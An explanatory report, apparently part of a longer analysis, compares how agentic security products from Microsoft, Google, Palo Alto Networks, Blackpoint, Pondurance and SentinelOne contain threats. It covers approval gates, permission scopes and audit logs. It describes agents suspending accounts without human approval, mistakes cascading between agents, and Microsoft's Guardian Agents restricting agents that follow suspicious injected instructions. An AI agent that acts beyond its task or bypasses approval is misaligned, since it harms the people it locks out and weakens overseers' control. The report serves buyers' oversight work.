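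| Agent or feature | What it does | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert Triage Agent | Assesses incoming alerts | Generally available |
| Attack Investigation Agent | Investigates incidents | Generally available |
| Detection Authoring Agent | Helps write rules that detect attacks | Generally available |
| Threat Intelligence Agent | Applies information about known threats | Generally available |
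| Recon Agent | Finds and confirms weaknesses | Generally available |
| Posture Prioritisation Agent | Helps decide which weaknesses to fix first | Generally available |
| Web App Pen Test Agent | Tests web applications for vulnerabilities | Preview |
| Risk Reduction Agent | Helps prioritise fixes across cloud services | Public preview |
| Vulnerability shielding | Protects systems that can't yet be patched, for example by changing network access or permissions | Preview |

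None of the generally available agents is described as isolating computers or disabling accounts. Vulnerability shielding comes closest, since it can change who or what reaches a system, but it protects against a possible attack and was still in preview. It is unclear from the product page and press coverage whether the Attack Investigation Agent can call an actuator after it finishes an investigation, or hand the case to a green agent that can.

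Descriptions of Perception as a whole are stronger than descriptions of its agents. Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026) reported that the released product carries out remediation under human supervision. Microsoft wrote on its November page that green agents "remediate and harden", but elsewhere on the same page that they only recommend actions. A customer who wants to know whether Perception can contain a particular threat should ask to see it do so.

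### Which actions count as high-impact?

During the preview, Microsoft wrote that "every high-impact action stays under human sign-off". In November, it wrote that customers approve high-impact actions and that Perception requests approval before "critical" ones. Neither page defines "high-impact" or "critical", and CrowdStrike likewise does not define "sensitive" for its Action Request gate.

The best evidence of what Microsoft planned comes from Montenegro, an analyst at the research firm Futurum. He wrote in July that Microsoft had left autonomous remediation out of the preview. He said it would add reversible actions, such as isolating a machine, later in the year, but would still require human approval for riskier ones, such as patching a host. If Microsoft followed this plan, an agent might isolate a laptop without asking anyone, because an analyst can reconnect it. The November product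 page doesn't confirm that autonomous isolation is available.

Reversibility is also a poor guide to how much harm an action can do. An approval rule based only on the type of action will treat locking out the clerk during a payroll run the same as locking her out on any other evening.

It is not clear how much of this the customer can change. Business Standard reported that security teams decide which actions need approval, but also that they must approve high-impact ones. Microsoft might set a minimum list that customers can add to, or customers might write the whole list, in which case "high-impact" means whatever an administrator has selected. In August, TechRepublic expected customers to establish which actions require approval, which fits the second reading better.

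United Nations University's *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* (2026), an assessment that draws on Microsoft's documentation, says high-impact actions "can require" approval. It lists whether customers can customise approval policies as a question buyers should ask. If customers decide which actions need approval, one wrong setting could remove approval from an action that shuts down a business. A fixed minimum would give them some protection against such mistakes.

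According to Business Standard, an automated playbook can also start by itself when an incident meets conditions the organisation has set, but teams still have to approve high-impact actions. So an agent that starts without a person can read logs, investigate and reach a conclusion. It is unclear from the available descriptions whether it can make any changes before the first approval and, if so, which ones.

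Suppose the firm has a Perception playbook that starts when an "impossible traveler" alert arrives and can disable accounts. It starts at 18:33 and finishes investigating at 18:36. If disabling an account counts as high-impact, the playbook waits for the analyst, who arrives at 19:00. She can then read the agent's reasoning and approve the action, reject it, suggest another or stop the session. If disabling an account doesn't count as high-impact, the playbook disables the clerk's account at 18:36, locking out both her and the attacker. Microsoft's product page doesn't define "high-impact", so the firm can't tell from it whether the playbook would act 24 minutes before the analyst arrives or wait for her.

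A firm can check whether the playbook waits for a person's approval by running it on a test account when nobody is available to approve the action. If the account still works an hour later, the approval step has worked. The test should also include a service account and a test server, because the result for one kind of target may not apply to another.

### What outside assessors could not establish

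Outside assessors wrote most of their analyses between the July announcement and the first days of the preview, so they had little evidence from customers and mainly examined Microsoft's claims, demonstrations and early documentation. Microsoft has since filled some of the gaps they found. TechRepublic complained in August that Microsoft had given no release date or simple public pricing, and the product has now been released with usage-based charges and a cost estimator. The questions about containment have been harder to answer.

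Foley (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Latest Security Play* that Microsoft officials gave no specifics on how actuators would work. They said only that actuators would help agents connect to actions while defenders remained in control. A security team could not tell from this what an actuator's action scope would be, such as whether it could isolate any computer in the company or only a named group of laptops.

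The published performance figures are of little help here. Microsoft reported a score of 95.95% on CyberGym, a benchmark that uses real software vulnerabilities, but TechRepublic pointed out that the score belongs to MDASH, a related Microsoft system that finds and fixes software flaws. United Nations University added that reproducing vulnerabilities well doesn't show that a system can avoid false alarms or make safe changes in a working company. For example, an agent that is excellent at finding flaws in code could still mistake an employee on holiday for an attacker.

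Microsoft's early demonstrations had a similar limit. According to Forrester, they covered only strengthening web applications, and the green agents could propose a fix by opening a pull request, a suggested code change that a developer can accept or refuse. An agent's mistakes do little harm at that point because nothing changes until somebody merges the code. Disabling an account has no such review step unless the approval gate provides one.

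Montenegro raised the same problem with Microsoft. Many intrusions begin when someone steals a password or talks a help desk into resetting one, and these intrusions are harder to express as flaws in code. Microsoft answered that the same agents could pursue stolen credentials. Montenegro found this reasonable but thought the difference between the demonstration and messier attacks was worth watching. The clerk's case is one of those messier attacks, since every system she used worked as intended. Futurum discloses that it does business with many technology companies, including some discussed in the article, though Montenegro's doubts don't obviously serve Microsoft's interests.

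Forrester was more worried about agents passing mistakes to each other. An agent may not take the same steps each time, and when several work together, one failure can lead to more. If a triage agent wrongly decides that the clerk's account is under attack, an investigation agent may accept that verdict and look for other victims. When a green agent then proposes a response, the analyst could see a consistent story about three employees that is based on one misread sign-in log. Forrester recommends giving each agent its own narrow permissions, so that people can trace what it did and it can't take irreversible actions.

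United Nations University asked what would happen when a recommendation turned out to be wrong, and how a customer would reverse it. It also asked whether a customer could enforce separation of duties, meaning that the person who sets up an action can't also approve it. Without that, one administrator could write the condition that starts a playbook, grant the agents their permissions and approve whatever they propose. This may be hard to avoid in a small team, but it makes the approval a much weaker check.

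When United Nations University published its assessment, the preview was only days old, and Microsoft had no public record of how the controls behaved when an agent was wrong, manipulated or working from bad data. The November product page describes more controls but doesn't provide such a record. TechRepublic suggested that customers collect some of this evidence themselves during a trial, by counting false positives and measuring the share of recommendations that analysts have to correct. For containment, a team should count wrongful actions separately, because an unnecessary patch recommendation and a wrongly disabled account cause different amounts of harm.

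### Guardian Agents and dynamic permissions

In October 2026, Microsoft announced Guardian Agents as an extension of Project Perception. They watch other AI agents in the organisation, such as coding assistants or agents that process expenses. They investigate why an agent's risk has changed and can "recommend or apply containment measures", according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray*. People keep control of objectives and "consequential decisions", but Microsoft has not published a list of these decisions either.

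A Guardian Agent has containment authority over other agents only if it can apply measures as well as recommend them. Help Net Security doesn't report which measures the agent can apply without a person.

Microsoft announced three controls for agents. Dynamic Permissions give an agent only the access it needs for an approved task, and only until the task ends. The agent can't gain authority that its user doesn't have, and higher-impact actions can require a verified person's approval. Dynamic Agent Risk continuously assesses an agent's risk from its configuration, its activity and the resources it can reach. Dynamic Conditional Access restricts the agent when that risk rises.

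Those restrictions can come in stages. In Microsoft's example, an agent that processes expenses encounters suspicious instructions and tries to do something unrelated to its task. The controls could take away its permission to approve expenses but let it continue reviewing them. If the risk rises further, they could isolate the agent's environment or stop the agent completely. This approach is gentler than CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch, and it may make administrators more willing to automate the first step, because an agent restricted by mistake could still review expenses.

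The same approach could suit agents that contain threats. A security agent might have the right to disable one employee's account only during one investigation, which would be much safer than a permanent right to disable anyone. But the rule that ties an agent's authority to its user's is hard to apply when an alert starts the agent, because there is no user. Microsoft gives agents their own identities, separate from the people who use or sponsor them, so the limit might come from the sponsor or a company-wide policy. Customers should find out which before they connect such an agent to a containment tool.

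The Guardian Agents' availability is also uncertain. Help Net Security gave no release date for them. Business Standard reported in November that some of the new controls on agents' permissions and risk remained in limited preview, and it didn't list the Guardian Agents among the products that customers could use. They also don't appear on Microsoft's November page for Perception. The evidence so far shows only that they have been announced, so customers who already run large numbers of agents shouldn't count on a Guardian Agent to restrain those agents.

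## What do Google and Palo Alto Networks let their agents execute?

Google's triage agent returns a verdict but doesn't contain threats. A separate feature, agentic automation, in preview in 2026, lets customers place the agent inside a playbook that isolates a computer or blocks a user. Palo Alto Networks' agents can choose and run containment actions themselves, although by default they ask the user for approval first. Both companies' published instructions show where a person can stop a containment action and which settings remove that check.

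### Google's Triage and Investigation agent

Google Security Operations collects an organisation's logs, runs detection rules on them and includes SOAR software for playbooks. Its Triage and Investigation agent runs on Google's Gemini models. Google expected to give this alert triage agent to selected customers in spring 2025. *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation* (WendyWillner, 2025) announced that the agent was open to everyone as a public preview in November 2025. It was generally available by April 2026, according to TechRadar's *An AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans*.

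The agent gathers evidence about an alert and returns a verdict of true positive or false positive, with a confidence score and an explanation. It can start automatically or when an analyst asks, and it covers different alerts in each case, according to Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation*, the documentation for using the agent in playbooks. An analyst can send it any alert except those imported from another product through a SOAR connector. By default, automatic investigations cover only alerts that Google's own detection rules raise from certain types of log.

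This could exclude the accounts clerk's case. If the firm sends its Microsoft sign-in logs to Google and a rule there detects the impossible travel, the agent may be able to investigate by itself. If the firm instead imports Microsoft's alert through a connector, the agent can't investigate it even when the analyst asks.

Google also has one agent that hunts for past attacks and another that writes new detection rules. Both were still in preview in June 2026. Neither contains threats, but the rule-writing agent can affect containment indirectly. If a customer adopts a poor rule from it, the triage agent has more harmless events to judge and may misjudge some of them.

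### A verdict inside a playbook

Agentic automation entered preview on 23 March 2026 (deSouza, 2026, *RSAC ’26*). Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026) still listed it as a preview on 9 June in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents*, and there is no clear evidence that it has left preview since. To use the feature, a customer opts in to the agent, drags it into a playbook as a step, and writes conditions based on its verdict and confidence.

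The table shows how the clerk's alert moves through a playbook based on Google's example. Google's example has no approval step before containment, so the firm added one.

| Step | What happens | What determines the result |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A sign-in from a second country raises an alert at 18:33 | A detection rule |
| Investigation | The agent examines the evidence while the playbook pauses | The language model |
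| Verdict | The agent returns "true positive" with a confidence score | The language model |
| Branch | The playbook reads the verdict and follows the matching path | A condition the firm wrote |
| Approval | The playbook waits for the analyst | The analyst |
| Containment | The playbook runs a "Block User" step | The playbook, on the user it has been given |

The model decides whether the clerk's account is under attack, and the playbook executes the response. Without the approval step, the model's verdict alone can lock her out, as in the arrangement described earlier. If the firm wants to revoke her sessions as well as block her, it has to add session revocation to the playbook in advance.

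Google's example playbook requires more confidence to close an alert than to contain a user. If the agent judges an alert to be a false positive, the playbook closes it only when the agent's confidence is high, and otherwise sends it to an analyst. If the agent judges it to be a true positive, the playbook moves to remediation steps such as "Isolate Host" or "Block User" at any level of confidence. Google may have left out a threshold to keep the example short, but a customer who copied it could lock someone out on a low-confidence verdict. Adding a confidence check to that branch would prevent this.

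The agent step also has a "Manual" setting, which requires an analyst to start the investigation. Once the agent returns its verdict, the playbook can continue to the containment step without anyone's approval. The analyst's only required decision would then come before she has seen any of the agent's evidence, though an administrator could mistake the setting for an approval gate.

Customers also choose what happens if the agent can't process an alert. The playbook can stop without containing anything, or it can skip the agent and continue without a verdict. Skipping is risky if, for example, the playbook closes false positives and sends everything else to containment. A missing verdict isn't a false positive, so the playbook could block the clerk because the agent failed to read her logs. Requiring an explicit "true positive" before containment avoids this.

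Ramsey and Chakravarty write that Google Security Operations helps customers "autonomously contain active attacks", and later that analysts keep "absolute control" of critical, high-impact actions. These statements can both be true of the same product, but only the customer's playbook shows which applies to a particular action. In April, LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité : Google veut infuser des agents IA de l’investigation à la remédiation* (2026) reported that Google's teams did not yet seem to fully agree on automatic remediation.

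### Five million alerts and 60 seconds

Google says its Triage and Investigation agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts and cuts a typical 30-minute manual analysis to 60 seconds. TechRadar reported these figures in April as covering the previous year, though TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* presented them as new in June. Over a year, 5 million alerts is about 13,700 a day across all of Google's customers, or about as many as three SOCs would produce at the average of 4,484 a day cited earlier.

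Both numbers measure investigation, so the agent could have investigated all 5 million alerts without containing anything. Google doesn't say how many verdicts were wrong, or how many led to isolating a computer or blocking a user.

The 60 seconds may also be a best case. LeMagIT reported that an investigation takes at least 60 seconds and can take up to 20 minutes, and it therefore considered Google's average badly skewed. The clerk's case would then get a verdict between 18:34 and 18:53. A playbook without an approval step would block her account within seconds of the verdict, which in the slowest case is only seven minutes before the analyst arrives at 19:00. If the playbook needs the analyst's approval, the account stays open until 19:00 even if the investigation takes only one minute.

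Customers can't send the agent every alert, either. Under a promotional offer that ran from April to June 2026, customers on the Enterprise plan could run up to 10 investigations an hour, and those on higher plans up to 20, according to LeMagIT. At those rates the agent could investigate 240 or 480 alerts a day, which is about 5% or 11% of the average SOC's load. This is enough for a team that chooses its alerts well. But a single attack can raise dozens of alerts within an hour, so a playbook that depends on the agent's verdict also needs a way to handle alerts the agent doesn't reach.

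### Palo Alto Networks turns its playbook software into agents

Palo Alto Networks has for years sold SOAR software called Cortex XSOAR. On 28 October 2025, it launched Cortex AgentiX as the next generation of XSOAR (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). According to Techzine, AgentiX will eventually replace XSOAR, but it had not done so by July 2026, when Palo Alto Networks' *What's New in Cortex* (2026) announced updates to both products. AgentiX was first available inside two of the company's other platforms, including XSIAM, its main platform for SOCs. A standalone version was planned for early 2026.

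According to Palo Alto Networks' *Key components and concepts*, an AgentiX agent, unlike a playbook, builds its own plan for a user's request from the actions assigned to it. An action can be a single command, a script, a prompt to a language model or a whole playbook. The agent can run several actions at once or in sequence.

The launch announcement listed six agents. Several have functions that could include containment, but only the Endpoint Investigation Agent has a precisely described containment action.

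| Agent | Announced functions | Role in containment |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint Investigation | Analyses computers, collects forensic evidence and contains hosts | Isolates computers through "every major EDR platform" |
| Network Security | Coordinates threat response and manages policies on Palo Alto Networks' and other firewalls | Could block traffic, though the announcement names no specific action |
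| Email Investigation | Searches for, analyses and contains email threats | Contains threats in email, by unspecified means |
| Cloud Security | Protects cloud systems and responds to threats there | Possible, but unspecified |
| IT | Installs upgrades and patches, troubleshoots, and sets up new users | None announced, although it changes systems |
| Threat Intelligence | Gathers information about attackers and related cases | None |

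The Endpoint Investigation Agent works across vendors, so restricting one vendor's agent may not prevent another from isolating a computer. For example, a firm that uses CrowdStrike's EDR might decide never to let Charlotte AI isolate a computer. If the firm also connects that EDR to AgentiX, Palo Alto Networks' agent could isolate the same computer. The firm would have to check the permissions in both products to know which agents can contain its laptops.

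As with Charlotte AI, isolating a laptop wouldn't help in the clerk's case. The attacker can also reach a mailbox in Microsoft's cloud without going through the firm's firewall. The firm would need to give an agent one action to disable accounts and another to revoke sessions. The agents' documentation gives revoking a user's access as an example of an action, and customers can also register their own commands.

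An administrator can open any agent in the Agentic Assistant Hub, the page where customers manage agents, to see which actions it has and whether each one works. Some built-in actions need extra software. An agent announced as able to contain hosts may therefore be unable to isolate any at a particular company until somebody installs and configures the connection to that company's EDR.

### Which actions wait for approval

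Palo Alto Networks marks some actions as "sensitive", and an agent needs the user's explicit approval before running one. CrowdStrike and Microsoft use similar words without defining them. Palo Alto Networks' *Manage actions* defines a built-in action as sensitive if it affects "system reality", and its examples include isolating an endpoint and revoking a user's access. AgentiX comes with more than 50 built-in actions, and an administrator can filter the list to see exactly which ones need approval.

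New actions that customers register are marked as sensitive by default, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Register actions*. Someone who overlooks the setting gets an agent that requests approval too often, which is safer than one that never does. But the person registering the action can clear the mark, and administrators can also remove it from built-in actions.

Palo Alto Networks promises in *Agentic Assistant security* that sensitive actions "never run automatically". This protection covers only actions marked as sensitive. If an administrator removes the mark from the action that disables accounts, an agent can disable an account as part of a plan without stopping, even though the action itself has not changed.

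Changing actions requires the right role. Product administrators have full rights by default and can give other users permission to manage actions, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant role based access control*. A firm should give that permission to very few analysts, because someone who finds the approval requests annoying might be able to switch them off for the whole team.

The agent asks for approval from the user who made the request. Suppose that at 19:00 the analyst asks an agent to investigate the clerk's alert and secure her account. The agent plans the work, reads the sign-in logs, and stops before disabling the account. The analyst then checks the evidence and approves. The analyst can catch the agent's mistakes, such as choosing the wrong account, but nobody else checks the analyst's judgement. A firm that wants a second person to approve isolating a critical server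 would need another control.

An action can contain a whole playbook, so one approval may start a long series of changes. The approver needs to know what the playbook does, not just its name.

When customers register an action, they can narrow it by hiding some of the command's optional inputs from the model and by setting default values. For example, a firm could hide the input that selects full or selective isolation so that the model can't change it. Palo Alto Networks advises against giving an agent many overlapping actions, because this can make it worse at choosing the right one. Yovanovich had a similar problem with long tool lists in CrowdStrike's AgentWorks.

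### Whose permissions apply, and what the logs record

When a user asks an AgentiX agent to act, the user's own permissions limit what the agent can execute, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Manage agents*. This applies even though the built-in agents have their own roles, which may include actions the user isn't allowed to run. For example, a trainee who isn't allowed to isolate servers can't have the Endpoint Investigation Agent do it.

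A custom agent has no more permissions than its creator, and its permissions change when the creator's do. Creators can share their agents with everyone in the organisation. If a senior analyst shares an agent that isolates servers, a trainee can open it, but the trainee's own permissions still apply. Customers can also restrict the commands that reach other companies' products, which adds a second limit if they have given someone too broad a role.

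Users can run agents from Slack with the same permissions they have in AgentiX, provided both accounts use the same email address. This lets an analyst respond while away from the SOC. But an attacker who takes over the analyst's Slack account might be able to use those permissions, so the firm needs to protect that account as carefully as the security product.

These rules assume that a user is present, but Palo Alto Networks says on its product page, *AI is making adversaries 100x faster*, that customers can also trigger an agent autonomously. The agents' documentation doesn't explain whose permissions apply then, or who receives the approval request if the agent reaches a sensitive action. CrowdStrike and Microsoft leave much the same question open. A customer can find out by having an alert start an agent overnight with a harmless test action marked as sensitive.

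For each action, AgentiX records which agent ran it and which user invoked the agent. Users can open the agent's plan to see how it interpreted the request, which steps it planned and which actions it used. If the agent disables the wrong clerk's account, these records can help the firm tell whether the analyst typed the wrong name or the agent misread it.

A separate log records administrators' activity, and Palo Alto Networks' *Auditing permissions* describes the log's entries as immutable. That log should show who removed the sensitive mark from an action, which might not appear in the record of the containment.

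Customers can also change the model behind their agents. In July 2026, Palo Alto Networks offered a choice of two Claude models and one Gemini model. Switching models can change the agent's decisions, even though its permissions and approval settings stay the same. A firm that has removed approval from an action after weeks of good results with one model should test that action with the new model before switching.

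### Responses that don't wait

Palo Alto Networks also offers Autonomous Playbooks, which analyse and remediate alerts from its own detection software without waiting for analysts. *What's New in Cortex (May '26)* (2026) introduced these workflows, which the company manages itself. According to its *Release Highlights*, the company switched them on by default for every new customer environment created from 31 May 2026, while existing customers had to ask for them.

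For a new customer, one part of the product could therefore need approval to isolate a computer while another remediates threats without it. By contrast, Charlotte AI does nothing by default until the customer configures it. The agents' approval settings may not apply to the Autonomous Playbooks, so a new customer should check which actions the playbooks can take before relying on those settings.

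The same release notes list Agentic Response as a separate feature that lets customers configure agents to investigate and resolve threats automatically. A CrowdStrike feature with the same name only investigates. In May, Palo Alto Networks offered its Agentic Response as a private preview that customers had to ask to join. In a July post, the company wrote that it had "released" both Agentic Response and Autonomous Playbooks in the May version. It may have counted the private preview as a release, so the post is weak evidence that every customer could turn on Agentic Response.

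In September, Palo Alto Networks (2026) announced that it had acquired Console, whose software lets people build agents' workflows by describing them in ordinary language. Nikesh Arora, the chief executive, said these workflows would help remediate issues automatically. At the earlier AgentiX launch, he said customers "can decide when [they] want the agent to be autonomous," according to CRN's *Palo Alto Networks Unveils AgentiX Automation Platform*.

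### The claim of a 98% faster response

Palo Alto Networks said at launch that AgentiX delivers "up to a 98% reduction in MTTR with 75% less manual work". MTTR is mean time to respond, as defined in the company's launch post, *The Agentic AI Platform for the Agentic Workforce of the Future* (2025). Neither the announcement nor the post explains how the company measured these figures, how many customers they cover, or what kinds of incident they include. The 98% figure is a maximum, so the typical reduction could be far lower.

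The date is another reason to doubt the figures, because the company published them on the day it launched AgentiX, when customers could have had little experience with the finished product. The figures may describe older software, which would explain how the company had results so early. A copy of a Palo Alto Networks marketing page, *Innovate with Us*, credits the same two numbers to the company's earlier security automation and presents AI agents as the next step. The copy is on an unofficial site, so it is only weak evidence.

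A 98% reduction is also hard to combine with human approval. The analyst reaches the clerk's alert 27 minutes after it appears. Cutting that by 98% would leave about 32 seconds, which is too short for an agent that has to wait for an analyst who is busy until 19:00. The claim could still hold for incidents in which the response runs automatically or an approver is always at the screen, but a customer that requires approval for every containment shouldn't expect a reduction close to 98%.

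The company also says it trained AgentiX on 1.2 billion real playbook executions. These could teach a model which steps companies usually take after a certain kind of alert, but they don't by themselves show that the response was right. If a playbook isolated a healthy server because of a false alarm, the record would contain the same steps as a correct isolation.

### A fixed playbook or a choice of tools

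In Google's agentic automation, the model answers one question, and the customer decides in advance what follows each answer. In Palo Alto Networks' AgentiX, the customer decides which actions are permitted, and the model chooses which of them to use, in what order and on which targets.

If Google's agent reaches a wrong verdict, it can trigger only the actions that the playbook allows. An AgentiX agent from Palo Alto Networks that misreads a log might also plan to disable employees' accounts, but by default the analyst has to approve those actions first.

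The fixed playbook is also easier to test. Google's example has three outcomes, so a team can test each branch with a suitable verdict. An AgentiX agent with ten actions has 90 possible two-step plans that use different actions, before counting the computers and accounts it could choose. The team can't test every plan, so it has to rely more on permissions and approvals.

An agent's freedom to choose its response is useful when the fixed response doesn't fit, as in the earlier example of the payroll run. Google's playbook can avoid locking out the clerk that evening only if someone built a branch for payroll in advance.

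AgentiX is the more flexible design, but it may act later. If the investigation succeeds, Google's playbook can start from an alert at 18:33 and block the account by 18:53 without an approval step. An analyst using AgentiX through its chat doesn't make a request until 19:00. To respond earlier, the firm would have to trigger the agent automatically and let it disable accounts without approval, which would remove the main protection against a bad plan.

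Each company also offers some of the other's approach. Google's customers can build their own agents and connect them to Google Security Operations through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to use outside tools. Palo Alto Networks' customers can include a language-model prompt in a playbook. Since July 2026, they have been able to require the answer in a fixed format so that later steps can read it, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Feature Enhancements*. The fixed format makes the playbook more reliable, but the model's verdict can still be wrong.

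A firm can also combine the two designs in AgentiX. It could write one script that disables an account and revokes its sessions, register the script as a sensitive action, and give the agent no other containment tools. The model would choose when to propose the script and for which account. The script would determine the containment steps, and the analyst could check the account name before anyone lost access.

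## Which managed services and startups let agents contain threats without sign-off?

Blackpoint Cyber and Pondurance, two managed detection and response (MDR) providers, have announced agents that can lock a user out of an account without human approval. SentinelOne and Torq sell software that lets customers choose to allow this. Other companies, including eSentire and Elastic, say that a person approves every action. Blackpoint goes furthest because automatic containment is part of its standard service and its own staff set the rules.

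### Blackpoint Cyber's AI SOC Agent

On 8 July 2026, Blackpoint Cyber (2026) announced that its AI SOC Agent was generally available for Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. The agent looks for signs that someone has stolen a password or a session, such as impossible travel or a suspicious inbox rule. When it is confident enough, it suspends the account, ends the active sessions and forces a password reset. The company's product page, *Attackers Move in Seconds Defenses Often Take Hours*, says there is "no ticket, no approval queue". The company says containment takes under two minutes on average and 21 seconds at the fastest.

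In a marketing example on the product page, the agent responds to a suspicious login in 21 seconds. It detects the login at 12:09:00 and reaches its confidence threshold four seconds later. It suspends the account at 12:09:11, ends the sessions and forces a password reset by 12:09:18, and notifies Blackpoint's analysts at 12:09:21, ten seconds after the suspension. Blackpoint calls this approach "human-in-the-loop", meaning that an analyst is available by phone afterwards.

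In the accounts clerk's case, an average response to the 18:33 alert would suspend her account by 18:35. Microsoft's delay of up to 15 minutes could leave the attacker in her mailbox until about 18:50, still ten minutes before the firm's own analyst is free. The password reset also matters because the fake sign-in page captured her password as well as her session.

Blackpoint also says early results showed a 98% cut in "containment processing time". If that is the same measure as the two-minute average, containment used to take up to 100 minutes. But the company doesn't define the term, so the figure might cover only one step of containment.

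Blackpoint Cyber called the agent "the first generally available autonomous response capability" in its press release, but only "our first" in *The Clock Is Ticking*, a post from the same day. The narrower claim is easier to believe, since Microsoft's attack disruption was already disabling accounts automatically in 2023.

The agent also does less than the name "AI SOC" suggests. It does not isolate computers on its own, because Blackpoint is still validating a version for endpoints, according to Blackpoint Cyber's *AI SOC That Acts in Seconds*. The company's identity service also covers Cisco Duo, a sign-in product, but human analysts contain the threats there.

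### Who sets Blackpoint's threshold, and who reverses a mistake?

Blackpoint's analysts set the confidence thresholds, the actions the agent may take and the conditions for taking them. Anything below the threshold goes to an analyst with the agent's reasoning. Blackpoint doesn't publish the thresholds, so a customer can't tell whether the agent acts at 90% confidence or 99.9%, or how often it is right at that level.

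Blackpoint tested the agent by having analysts check each of its recommendations against what they would have done themselves. Gagan Singh, the chief executive, told Fairfield (2026), in *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution*, that "we intentionally had the AI stop at the recommendation stage for a long time". Blackpoint let the agent act only once its recommendations consistently matched the analysts' choices.

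That is a sensible way to introduce an agent, but Blackpoint has published neither the agreement rate nor the number of accounts the agent has wrongly suspended since. Agreement with analysts also has the same weakness as CrowdStrike's figure, because the agent can learn the analysts' mistakes. Blackpoint's descriptions of its training data also differ, from hundreds of breaches and nearly a million accounts in the press release to thousands of breaches and millions of accounts in the launch post.

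Blackpoint includes the agent in every tier of its identity service at no extra charge. Its launch material doesn't mention a way to opt out, require approval, or exempt particular accounts. A customer that wants to exempt its emergency administrator account, used when every other account is locked, should ask before signing whether that's possible.

If the agent suspends the wrong person, the customer contacts Blackpoint and an analyst re-enables the account "immediately". The team then reviews what triggered the action and adjusts the model. This process starts only when somebody complains. Blackpoint sells to managed service providers, which run IT for smaller businesses, so a clerk locked out at 18:35 would probably call her provider's help desk, which would then call Blackpoint. If the help desk closes at 18:00, having a Blackpoint analyst on duty all night is of little help to her.

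A correct suspension can also be reversed. Some firms keep their accounts in an on-premises directory and copy changes from it to Microsoft 365. In a sample incident summary, Blackpoint warns these firms to disable the on-premises account too, because the next synchronisation could otherwise re-enable the one the agent suspended. For these firms, the 21-second containment may last only if somebody at the firm disables the on-premises account.

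### Does a language model make Blackpoint's decision?

Blackpoint hasn't said outright that its system uses a language model. It describes a proprietary model trained on analysts' decisions, with a machine-learning filter that separates real threats from noise. The best evidence for a language model comes from Singh, who told Fairfield that the AI would "investigate an incident, reason through it, reach a conclusion" and follow the company's standard procedures. That sounds like a language-model agent, but it would also fit a system in which a conventional classifier produces the confidence score and a language model writes the explanation.

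A classifier that reads only login times, locations and device types can misjudge them, but an attacker can't persuade it with written text. That becomes a risk if the agent is a language model that also reads emails or the names of inbox rules, since an attacker may have written them. Until Blackpoint says which it uses, its agent is strong evidence of automatic containment but weaker evidence of containment by a language model.

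### Pondurance's Kanati

Pondurance (2026) described similar authority a few months before Blackpoint, when it launched Kanati, a group of AI agents within its MDR service, on 20 March. Kanati acts on its own when it has high confidence in its verdict on a threat, and sends ambiguous cases to analysts. It runs on Amazon Bedrock, a service for running language models and similar AI models, though Pondurance doesn't say which model produces the verdicts.

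On 31 March, Pondurance announced MDR Essentials, a cheaper service in which Kanati runs autonomously from detection to containment. The company promised it by 30 April 2026. Help Net Security's *Pondurance MDR Essentials uses autonomous SOC to tackle AI-driven attacks* (2026) lists what Kanati can do automatically when it finds a compromised account:

- end all of the user's sessions in Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace
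- revoke the tokens that would let an attacker return without signing in
- make the user register again for multi-factor authentication, where policy permits
- restrict or suspend the account "pending analyst review" in higher-risk cases

Pondurance also mentions automatic password resets for Microsoft 365. The announcement refers to isolating computers as well, but doesn't give the conditions for it.

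The last item on the list seems to mean that Kanati suspends the account first and an analyst then decides whether the suspension should continue. That would be a useful compromise, because the attacker would lose access at once and a person would look at the case even if the employee didn't complain. Blackpoint notifies an analyst of every suspension but doesn't say that the analyst reviews each one.

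Kanati's list also allows a milder response. If Kanati ended the clerk's sessions and reset her password without suspending her account, she could choose a new password and finish the payroll run. Blackpoint describes suspension as part of every automatic response, so under its service she would have to wait for somebody to re-enable her account.

Pondurance claims "sub-second containment", but also an average investigation time of just under two minutes. Both can be true only if containment time is measured from the end of the investigation. In the clerk's case, the attacker would then keep access for about two minutes after the alert, roughly the same as with Blackpoint. The company's 90% figure is also inconsistent, referring to faster threat analysis in March's launch post and to the time from detection to containment in the announcement eleven days later.

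According to the launch post and Pondurance's *Kanati Agentic SOC*, customers can opt out of Kanati by email, phone or support ticket if regulations bar them from using AI. Pondurance doesn't mention a setting that lets Kanati investigate but requires an analyst to approve each suspension. It promises that when the service contains a threat, it will quickly notify named contacts by phone, email or message and explain in plain language what it did and what they should do next.

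### SentinelOne's Purple AI

SentinelOne sells EDR software, and its AI product, Purple AI, has gained authority in stages. In October 2024, the company introduced automatic investigations that ended in a recommended verdict. In November 2025, SentinelOne's *AI Security Realized* described the next stage as "AI work approved by humans", with response actions in preview.

On 17 June 2026, SentinelOne opened Agentic Investigation to all its EDR customers. When the software flags an alert as both critical and malicious, Purple AI gathers evidence, builds a timeline and returns a verdict of true positive, false positive or unknown. Language models clearly take part in the investigation, since SentinelOne's *The Agentic SOC* names Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and the company's own Ultraviolet models.

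Purple AI's verdict can trigger an action automatically or send the analyst a recommendation, depending on the configuration, according to Techzine's *SentinelOne launches Purple AI Agentic Investigation for customers*. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne turns Purple AI loose to investigate threats on its own* (2026) reported that Purple AI reaches a conclusion and "moves to shut the threat down". SentinelOne described it more cautiously: "Investigations run autonomously. Response stays on your terms." Switching on the investigations therefore does not necessarily give Purple AI authority to contain threats. That depends on the response policies, which the administrator needs to check separately.

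These policies should also cover the "unknown" verdict. The safest rule, as with a missing verdict in Google's playbooks, is to contain a threat only after an explicit "true positive".

In August, SentinelOne announced what it called closed-loop response. Customers decide where Purple AI may act by itself and where it must stop for approval. A language model can read the findings of an investigation and choose the next step, and the workflow can use response blocks that the customer's team has built and tested. This gives the model more freedom than Google's fixed playbooks but less than Palo Alto Networks' free choice of tools. If the model can call only a few tested blocks, it can't invent an untested response, though it might still choose the wrong block.

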